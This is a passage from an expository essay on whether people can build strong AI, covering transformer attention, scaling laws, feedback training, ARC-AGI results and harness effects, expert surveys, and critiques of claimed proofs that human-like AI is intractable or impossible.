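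Take the phrase "muddy river bank", where the network has to settle what kind of bank this is. Suppose the query for "bank" is (2, 1):

| Word | Key | Score | e^score | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |
| river | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (2, 0) |
| bank | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

Each share is e^score divided by the column's total of 11.11, so the shares add up to 1. The network then mixes the values in those proportions:

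0.245 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (2, 0) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (1.67, 0.09)

It adds this result to the list for "bank". If the first entry stood for water and the second for money, "bank" would now lean heavily towards water. Real lists have thousands of entries, few with such a neat meaning. A real transformer also divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and it runs many attention steps in parallel in each layer.

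In this procedure, people supplied a way for parts of an input to exchange information, and training determined what information those parts exchange. Nothing in it concerns grammar, or even language. During training, the network can process all the words of a text at once, which suits graphics cards very well.

### Predicting the next word

The training task is older than the architecture. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text to estimate how predictable English is. A language model does the same with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 if p is 25% and 0.69 if p is 50%. Training uses gradient descent to reduce the average loss.

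Nobody has to label text to train a language model, because the text already contains the words the model has to predict. For ImageNet, people had to check 14 million photographs. But people wrote the text, so a language model still learns from an enormous amount of earlier human thinking.

Almost any knowledge can help with predicting the next word, even though the task sounds too simple to produce intelligence. Lenat had thought a program would need hand-entered facts to tell who "they" are in his sentence about the police and the demonstrators. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, on 273 pronoun questions of this type. It got about 88% right without any hand-entered facts. Some of the questions had appeared in its training text, but it did only slightly worse on the others.

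GPT-3 could also translate, answer trivia questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. It did many of these things badly, but it had learned many abilities from one training task.

### A formula for size

Also in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its size, data and computing power increase. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such a curve to small transformers. With their exponent, it is

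L = 1.9 + a × C^(−0.093)

where L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and a is a constant. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, because text is never fully predictable.

Suppose a network has a loss of 3.9, which is 2.0 above the floor. Ten times as much computing multiplies the 2.0 by 10^(−0.093), or 0.807:

| Computing | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
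|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.90 | 1 in 49 |
| 10× | 3.51 | 1 in 34 |
| 100× | 3.20 | 1 in 25 |
| 1,000× | 2.95 | 1 in 19 |
| no limit | 1.90 | 1 in 7 |

Halving the distance to the floor takes about 1,700 times as much computing, but that figure depends heavily on the exponent. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of 0.154 with different text and tokens, and with that exponent, halving the distance takes only about 90 times as much.

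The smoothness is more useful to a builder than the exact numbers, because a team can train a few small networks, draw the curve, and estimate the loss of a network a thousand times as expensive before paying for it. By contrast, when Nielsen's digit network failed, the result didn't show what to change. The formula predicts the average loss, but not which abilities will appear at a given loss.

Kaplan and colleagues also made an important mistake when they advised putting most extra computing into larger networks. For a hundredfold increase in computing, their rule implies about 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, so about ten times each. Their 70-billion-parameter network, Chinchilla, beat one with 280 billion parameters that had used about as much computing. Networks built on the earlier advice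 had the wrong proportions but still worked well, so at least for this choice, a partly correct design was good enough to learn from.

### Feedback from people and from programs

A network that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to turn it into an assistant:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the network trains on them.
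2. The network produces several answers to each new request, and people rank them.
3. A second network learns to give each answer a score r, so that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). This is the σ from the digit network, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance.
4. Further training adjusts the first network to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

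People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter network trained this way to those of the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The algorithms are not especially clever. Hashimoto notes in *Back to the future*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that simple methods work quite well at this stage if the data are right.

A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit of information, like the rewards that Turing thought too slow for educating a machine. Training on these comparisons still works because the network has already learned most of what it knows from text. Text has been a good substitute for the symbolic language in which Turing wanted to instruct his child machine.

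Human preferences are a poor guide when the judge can't tell a correct proof from a plausible one. A program can do the judging when a mathematics problem has a known answer or code has tests. The network writes, say, sixteen solutions to a problem, the program checks them, and training makes solutions like the successful ones more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised one network's score on a hard high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek gave the network no worked solutions to imitate at this stage, though it had earlier trained it on a great deal of human mathematics.

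Learning from success and failure goes back to Samuel's checkers program, so the delay needs explaining. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes it partly to weak starting points, since language models first had to become good enough to earn some reward without special help. If a network solves a problem 5% of the time, a set of sixteen attempts has a 56% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one set in 62,500 contains a success, which leaves the network almost nothing to learn from.

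That also limits the method. If the network never gets a task right and nobody can divide it into easier ones, the task is much like the parity problem, where partial progress brought no reward.

### How concentrated the gains were

Counting ideas by hand is a bit arbitrary, because anyone writing a history can make five of them look decisive. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each idea contributed, starting from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That means people using the methods of 2023 could match an older result with 1/22,000 of the computing. The gain could have come from hundreds of small improvements or from a handful of large ones.

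Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time, such as the activation function or the method for adjusting weights. They measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the improvements together, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this scale, compared with 21.7 if the separate savings had multiplied.

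Then they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. To reach a modest loss, the transformer needed about an eighth of the computing, and to reach a lower one it needed about a 29th. The advantage grows with scale, so they extended the trend to the size of a large training run in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
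| Balancing parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Savings multiply, so the shares compare logarithms: log 352 is 72% of log 3,360. Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain.

The total is shaky. It rests on networks with at most 29 million parameters and falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, or many small ideas that the experiments missed, might explain the gap. An earlier version of the study put the total at 6,930, but 89% of the gain in that version depended on scale, so the finding that most of the gain depended on scale has held up better than the total. The study covers only learning from text, and only up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the later step to models that reason at length before answering was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing.

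The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, seems to contradict this. In a small-scale experiment, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined each year's published model design with each year's public collection of text, from 2019 to 2025. Better text improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. But the 2019 design was GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Both results can hold if one big architectural idea came first and choosing better text produced most of the later efficiency gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality and a few scale-dependent changes may explain most of the measured gains.

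Patel and his co-author admit that small experiments have their own bias. A small network has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Many design changes made little difference to efficiency because they were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down.

This is good news for the learning reply, but a field that gets most of its gains from a few discoveries may wait a long time for the next one. Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may similarly depend on fundamentally new architectures. They add that a great idea can look ordinary in a small test because its advantage appears only at scale. Some designs might even lose to their rivals when small and beat them when large, so small experiments would miss them. The transformer already had a clear lead in the small experiments,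 but we wouldn't know about ideas that researchers overlooked.

### Two hundred lines and a trillion numbers

Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, published a working language model in 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. The code defines the transformer, calculates gradients, runs the training loop and generates new text. Karpathy described everything else in such systems as "just efficiency".

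According to a summary on MarketNews, the program has 4,192 parameters and trains on a laptop in about a minute, then generates plausible new names. Its loss falls from about 3.3 to 2.37. Guessing uniformly among the 27 possible tokens (the letters and a marker for the end of a name) gives a loss of −ln(1/27), or about 3.30. A loss of 2.37 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 11.

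People clearly did not write down what a modern language model does. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters that anyone can download. That is 5 billion parameters for every line of Karpathy's program, compared with about 322 for every line of Nielsen's program in his digit network.

The comparison makes the learning reply look stronger than it is, though. Karpathy's 200 lines could not train Kimi in any reasonable time. A real system needs code that divides the work among thousands of processors and recovers when some of them fail. Large runs also go wrong in ways small ones don't, for example when the slopes suddenly become huge. But even if the real program had a million lines, training would have set a million numbers for each line.

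A bigger omission from a count of lines is the human judgment in the data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for, so many people had already picked out the better pages. By 2025 researchers were training separate classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. People also wrote the sample answers, ranked thousands of others, and built the mathematics and programming tasks with their automatic checks.

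Much of the data work consists of trying a filter, training a small model and checking whether it performs better. A competent team can do this without understanding intelligence, and Patel's article mentions the suggestion that automated researchers could do it too. The work is laborious, but building Cyc was too, and Cyc never learned to read.

### What happened to the specific objections

In the 2010s, many critics argued that networks lacked a particular ability that human-level intelligence needs. Long and Bergal compiled a list of these abilities for AI Impacts, including common sense, causal models, transferring lessons between tasks, and combining familiar parts in new ways.

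Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni demonstrated the last of these in 2017. Their networks learned to follow commands like "walk twice" and "jump", but almost always failed on "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks that required this kind of recombination, and it did about as well as people. They had been right about the earlier networks, but the solution was a different training procedure, not a new theory of thought.

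Other objections seem stronger. Brooks had named robot arm control as a problem that had gone unsolved for decades. By November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a Google system was sorting parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is useful, but it is one task in a controlled setting. Marcus's complaint that networks need too much data has held up. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while large models train on 10 trillion tokens or more. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples, and thinks developers have mostly given them far more and better data.

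### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is the clearest record of an objection being tested. François Chollet, then at Google, began this series of puzzles in 2019 to measure abilities that memorisation can't provide. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and GPT-3 solved none of them.

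ARC-AGI-2 introduced harder puzzles in 2025, and scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly contest, credits much of the early progress to "refinement loops", in which a program proposes a solution for one puzzle, tests it, uses the result to improve the proposal, and repeats. Some teams did this by training a very small network (7 million parameters) on the puzzles themselves. The progress therefore depended partly on an idea people added, and not only on the size of the networks. The same report notes that four leading AI companies had begun publishing their ARC-AGI scores. This gave them a reason to aim at the test, so some of the improvement may be specific to puzzles like these.

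The first two versions of ARC-AGI are passive, because the solver sees all the evidence at once. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan a way to win. Winning in fewer actions earns a higher score. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score at launch was 0.50%.

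According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in September 2026. ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% that day. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two versions of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In the standard harness, which produced the lower score, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

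| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that with this kind of memory, even the setting with no extra reasoning beat the best standard result by 34 points. The article also corrected a widespread comparison, which TNW had published too, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

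The early low scores also partly reflected the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official harness. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept and its long conversations were condensed. A critic in March could easily have mistaken the effect of a memory setting for a missing mental ability. But somebody had to design that memory, and it made a very large difference.

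ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls this effectively human parity on the benchmark.

But ARC Prize also wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI," and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and an end, and ARC Prize thinks they leave out much of the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. That seems right, though each version of the test has stopped being an objection within a few years of its release, the latest in about six months.

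OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, give some idea of what remains to be done. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own figures, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also said that on a test using real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It therefore got more than a third of them wrong at least once, on work that a company would want done right every time.

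### Researchers who expect more to be needed

Yann LeCun, the pioneer of convolutional networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are not a workable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text is too thin a source. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes deliver 2 million bytes per second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes

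which is about as much as the text behind a large language model. LeCun wants networks that learn from video and predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form, without predicting every pixel. The obvious difficulty with the calculation is that children born blind grow up just as intelligent. In any case, LeCun is recommending another kind of learned network, so he disagrees about the architecture and the data and still expects builders to find a way.

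Gary Marcus, who that month also rejected the idea that Astra is AGI, has argued for decades that networks have to work with explicit symbols and rules. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote its notes in its own compact shorthand, with rules and coordinates. When a different harness let it run code, it built a separate solver for each part of a maze game. Marcus can say that this proves the value of symbols, and his opponents can reply that nobody had to build them in. Both seem right, and the second point matters more for whether people are clever enough to build strong AI.

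The broadest evidence of doubt comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The report lists 67% of respondents as mainly academic and 19% as working in corporate research. They answered before most of the ARC-AGI-2 results, and "current approaches" is vague. Someone who doubted scaling in early 2025 might or might not have counted a year of extra training on checkable problems as scaling. Still, the survey shows that many informed people doubted that scaling current approaches would be enough.

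A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), looks much more optimistic. Its panelists, answering in April and May, estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The institute's superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

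The two surveys are compatible, because a person can believe that current methods will fall short and also that somebody will think of better ones within 75 years. Someone who believes both is confident in human ingenuity, or in machines that assist it.

The remaining 20% comes from the median forecast of a group whose members disagree, so it is not the share of experts who think AGI is impossible. It also covers many outcomes unrelated to human ingenuity. Strong AI might arrive in 2110, or a war or a ban might stop the work. A system might do everything required but cost six times as much as a person, or it might exist while half the panel still disputes the definition. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how an earlier question about what a panel would say led to a misreading of the results, after which the institute revised its report.

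The 20% is more useful as an upper limit on the chance that people will never be clever enough to build strong AI. In that case there would be no AGI in 2100 for the panel to agree on, so a panelist who answers 80% has to put the chance at 20% or less, unless they expect their colleagues to wrongly agree that AGI exists. The same 20% also has to cover late arrival, bans, cost and arguments over definitions, which leaves less for a lack of ingenuity, though the panel's question doesn't measure how much less.

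## Claimed proofs that strong AI cannot be built, 2022 to 2026

A proof that strong AI cannot be built would end the argument, and two groups have claimed to have one. In 2022 Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in a book that brains are too complex for any mathematical model that could run on a computer. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem that no training method can produce human-like behaviour in a realistic amount of time. The theorem is more precise than the book's argument and directly targets the learning reply.

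### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem starts from a thought experiment about an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a machine to behave like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They also give Ingenia data about human behaviour that contain no errors and nothing irrelevant, and allow any training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They reason that whatever is infeasible for Ingenia is also infeasible for real engineers, who work under worse conditions.

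This goes further than the ingenuity claim. Ingenia already has every method anyone will ever think of, so if the theorem is right, being cleverer would not help.

Van Rooij and colleagues call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | a situation, written as a string of n binary digits |
| b | a behaviour, also written as a string of digits |
| D | the source of Ingenia's data, which supplies pairs of a situation and a human response to it |
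| B | the set of all possible behaviours |
| B_s | the behaviours that a person might show in situation s |
| A | the program Ingenia is looking for, with a description of at most K digits |
| δ(n) | the smallest acceptable chance that training finds a good enough A |
| ε(n) | the margin by which A has to beat chance |

If |B| is the number of behaviours in B, and |B_s| the number in B_s, then picking a behaviour at random succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia needs a program for which

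Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This standard is very low. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and a person might show any of four of them. Choosing at random would then succeed 0.39% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², or 0.01%, Ingenia's program only has to behave like a person 0.40% of the time, or about once in 250 situations.

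Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that even this is "intractable". A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer running a billion steps per second finishes in a millisecond. A method that needs 2^n steps would need about 10^30, which would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

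Strictly speaking, van Rooij and colleagues proved that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no fast solution, though nobody has proved it. NP-hardness concerns how the required computation grows with n, not how much is needed at any particular size. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, but to derive that timescale from the theorem, they would need to know how large n is for a human situation and how fast the required computation grows.

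### The proof

The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for a problem already known to be hard.

That other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Some source supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is a single digit. Exactly one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program with a description of at most k digits predicts y from x every time.
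- No program of that size is right more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)) of the time, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 100 and c = 1/2, the second limit is about 50.1%, so the task is to decide whether there is a perfect program or essentially none. This can be hard because the perfect program may be one of an astronomical number of candidates, and the examples may contain no usable hint about which one it is. Hirahara proved the hardness result in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), answering a question that had been open since at least 1990.

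The reduction runs as follows:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast training method M that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and give M the examples.
3. M produces a program A. Test A on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

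If a perfect program exists, M finds a program that does better than chance with probability at least δ(n) on each run. If that probability is 1%, 500 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success, and a million fresh examples are enough to tell a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50.1% of the time. If no program does better than chance, M can't find one. So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and since that problem is intractable, M can't exist.

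### Where the human data disappear

The logic is fine, but D changes in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that D was supposed to be a source of human behaviour. Step 2 instead uses whatever source the hard problem supplies, and a method that learns well from people need not work on that source.

A cryptographic hash function scrambles a message into a string of digits that looks random. A computer can calculate it instantly, but nobody knows how to learn it from examples. Ingenia's method might be excellent at learning how people argue, joke and plan a holiday, yet useless at predicting hashes. Since that involves no contradiction, the proof by contradiction fails.

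In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require the method to work for any distribution. Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work with this requirement, but it then shows only that no fast method can learn every function that a computer can calculate quickly. Computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984, and building strong AI does not require such a method.

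The proof would also rule out tasks that are known to be possible. It uses no fact about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" would give the result that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet AlexNet learned to do it in under a week. ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas the theorem is about growing n, but Guerzhoy gives a second example that works at any size, which is deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The same proof would imply that this is intractable, although a very simple program can do it.

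Van Rooij has stressed that D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to generate samples from it in a reasonable time. This condition rules out very little. A computer can quickly generate gibberish that no person would write, or chess moves that break the rules. Human behaviour has much structure that the condition does not capture.

The same mistake undermines the claim that the task is at least as hard for real engineers as it is for Ingenia under ideal conditions. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier, but having to learn from every possible source makes it harder, perhaps enormously so. Van Rooij and colleagues did not show that it is easier overall.

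### Easy cases of a hard problem

A problem can be NP-hard in general and still have easy cases. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, or SAT, the first problem that anyone proved to be NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check). SAT asks whether some choice of true and false makes a whole list of conditions hold together. In the special case called 2-SAT, every condition has only two parts. For example:

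- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or C
- not A, or not C

If A is true, the second condition requires C to be true and the fourth requires C to be false, so A must be false. The first condition then makes B true, the third makes C true, and all four conditions hold.

When a condition has only two parts and one is false, the other must be true. Each guess therefore forces further values until it either reaches a contradiction or permanently settles some letters. A list with 100 letters has about 10^30 combinations of true and false, but this method needs at most 200 guesses. If conditions have three parts, ruling out one leaves a choice between the other two, and the number of guesses can grow much larger.

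SAT is NP-hard, but 2-SAT, a special case of it, can be solved in polynomial time. The NP-hardness of SAT therefore doesn't establish whether a particular list of conditions will be difficult. Similarly, a proof that a problem is hard for arbitrary data doesn't establish whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

In practice, the easy cases are common. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve SAT problems with millions of conditions. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, AI and other advances have delivered most of the benefits that people expected if P equalled NP, while secret codes remain unbroken. Codes are an exception because cryptographers deliberately look for problems with no structure that an attacker could use.

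### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems concern the need for structure. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight inputs, and a learner has seen the answers for six. The last two answers could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. A learner that predicts 01 gets one, two, zero or one of them right, an average of one out of two. Any other prediction has the same average. So averaged over every possible rule, no learning method does better on new inputs than any other, or than tossing a coin.

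Almost all of the rules included in "every possible rule" are as patternless as the random photograph labels that Zhang and colleagues used. Networks succeed with real labels because those labels follow patterns, so an average over every possible rule does not show that machine learning must fail in the real world.

To succeed, a learner needs an inductive bias that suits the problem, as convolution suits photographs. A report on a talk by van Rooij, published on the Dutch linguistics site Neerlandistiek (2024), described the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification matters because an inductive bias adds such an assumption, a preference for some models over others.

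The right bias can make an enormous difference. Gradient descent fails on secret-subset parity, the problem of telling whether an odd number of the switches in a secret subset are on. According to *The subset parity learning problem*, almost certainly no choice of architecture, starting values or settings will make it succeed once there are enough switches.

But a learner that assumes from the start that the answer is a parity can solve the problem with school algebra. Take three switches:

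| Switches on | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | odd |
| 2 and 3 | odd |
| 1, 2 and 3 | even |

The first and last rows differ only in switch 3, and the answer changes, so switch 3 is in the secret subset. The second row then shows that switch 2 is not in the subset, and the first row shows that switch 1 is. With 30 switches, about 35 random examples are usually enough to identify the subset.

Someone still has to think of trying parity. Guerzhoy concedes that people may never find a good inductive bias for strong AI, and says only that nobody has proved they won't. The claim that human ingenuity is not enough could therefore still be true, but the theorem does not support it. Children are some evidence that a suitable bias exists, but not that engineers can find one.

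### Whether someone could repair the proof

A working version of the theorem would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy considers an argument that might not need one. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms produce outputs that no method can learn from examples, so perhaps part of human behaviour is provably unlearnable.

In an extreme case, a person encrypts a message with a secret random key of the same length. No machine can learn to predict the result if the key is missing from its data, but no other person could predict it either, so this is hardly a failure of intelligence.

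In less extreme cases, a network's ability to learn depends largely on whether the data include the person's intermediate steps. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua showed in 2022 that networks can learn secret-subset parity if the training examples include the running tally after each switch, because each step then combines only two digits. People usually write down such steps when they do long calculations, and a great deal of text contains them. The text also contains programs for many of the algorithms people use.

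Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. His argument leaves that question as open as it was before the theorem. His reply appeared in 2026 in the same journal as van Rooij and colleagues' paper.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues knew that existing AI systems look like counterexamples. They called them "decoys" and argued that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Strict tests reveal many mistakes that no person would make. But the theorem's standard is performance only slightly better than chance, so even a long list of mistakes does not show that a system falls below it.

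GPT-3 got about 88% of its pronoun questions right, where guessing gets 50%. Language models also do much better than chance on questions about documents hundreds of pages long, which weakens one reply open to van Rooij and colleagues, that short questions are the easy cases with small n. They apply their conclusion to language and perception as well as to whole minds, so these results are harder for them to dismiss.

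### Later formal work

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory*, sorted well-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they involve. Many objections that seem to be about what a network can represent are actually about what it can learn from a feasible amount of data. One example is LeCun's argument that networks need a model of the world, since a large enough network could represent such a model. Learnability is therefore the main point of disagreement, and the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is a rare attempt to settle it formally.

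Guerzhoy also objected more broadly that the Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely accident happened here. He finds the first easier to believe. Observation selection effects make the accident less absurd than it sounds. Also, unlike Ingenia, evolution did not have to match a given record of behaviour. His objection is therefore stronger against van Rooij and colleagues' sweeping claim that creating human-like minds is intractable than against their theorem.

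Hirahara, whose hardness result the theorem relies on, has since studied when learning is possible. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) constructs a method that can continue a sequence of symbols from any unknown process. Its running time grows only as a power of the time the process takes. The method works only if computers can efficiently estimate the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. Most cryptographers think this is unlikely, because it would let attackers break standard codes. The result therefore suggests that the obstacle to learning everything is the kind of hardness that makes codes secure, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains much of it.

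Another line of work questions whether the goal is well defined. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that generality only makes sense relative to a stated collection of tasks, how often each comes up, and a budget of time and computing. Without these, he argues, a claim about general intelligence is undefined rather than false. He adds that "human-level" doesn't supply a definition, because people differ so much and, as Yampolskiy also holds, are not general themselves. The argument is as much a problem for anyone trying to prove AGI impossible as for companies that announce it. Builders don't need a full definition, only a list of things people do and a machine that does them at least as well.

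### Brains as complex systems

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, based their case on physics and biology. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), has two main premises. The first is that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system. The second is that nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets the model do the same job on a computer.

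They call a system "complex" when its parts and their interactions keep changing, energy flows through it constantly, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings. Having many parts is not enough. Small differences in a complex system can also grow very quickly. The solar system, by contrast, has a small set of bodies and one dominant force, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

A simple formula, 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number x between 0 and 1, is enough to show the last of these. The tenth result is about 0.04 if x starts at 0.300, and about 0.62 if it starts at 0.301. Someone who measures the starting point with an error of 0.001 therefore can't predict where the system will be ten steps later. A brain has billions of neurons, and nobody can measure them all exactly.

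But strong AI only has to imitate intelligent behavior, which is a different task from predicting it. A computer that starts the formula from 0.301 can't predict the system that started from 0.300, yet it produces the same kind of behavior. Likewise, a machine does not have to predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday to say something equally intelligent.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, made two replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He first argued that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the job is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They do not show that it is logically impossible, or that nobody will develop a different kind of theory. This seems right, and it turns their argument back into a version of the ingenuity claim, because whether the limit lasts depends on whether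 people can find better methods.

Rapaport's second reply is that a perfect model may be unnecessary and might not help. Engineers use approximate models of turbulent air to design aeroplanes that fly well. A brain model that reproduced every neuron's noise and every memory lapse would be more accurate than a simpler one, but no better at tasks such as chemistry.

The learning reply can go further, because a learned network does not have to model the brain. AlphaGo Zero contained no model of any Go player's brain. A language model learns from text that human brains produced, without representing their neurons. The second premise could therefore be true of brains without ruling out a network that does what brains do.

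Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would never master ordinary dialogue. Training works when the examples are a fair sample of the inputs the network will receive later. But human conversation keeps changing, and either speaker can take it anywhere, so they argued that no collection of past conversations is a fair sample of future ones.

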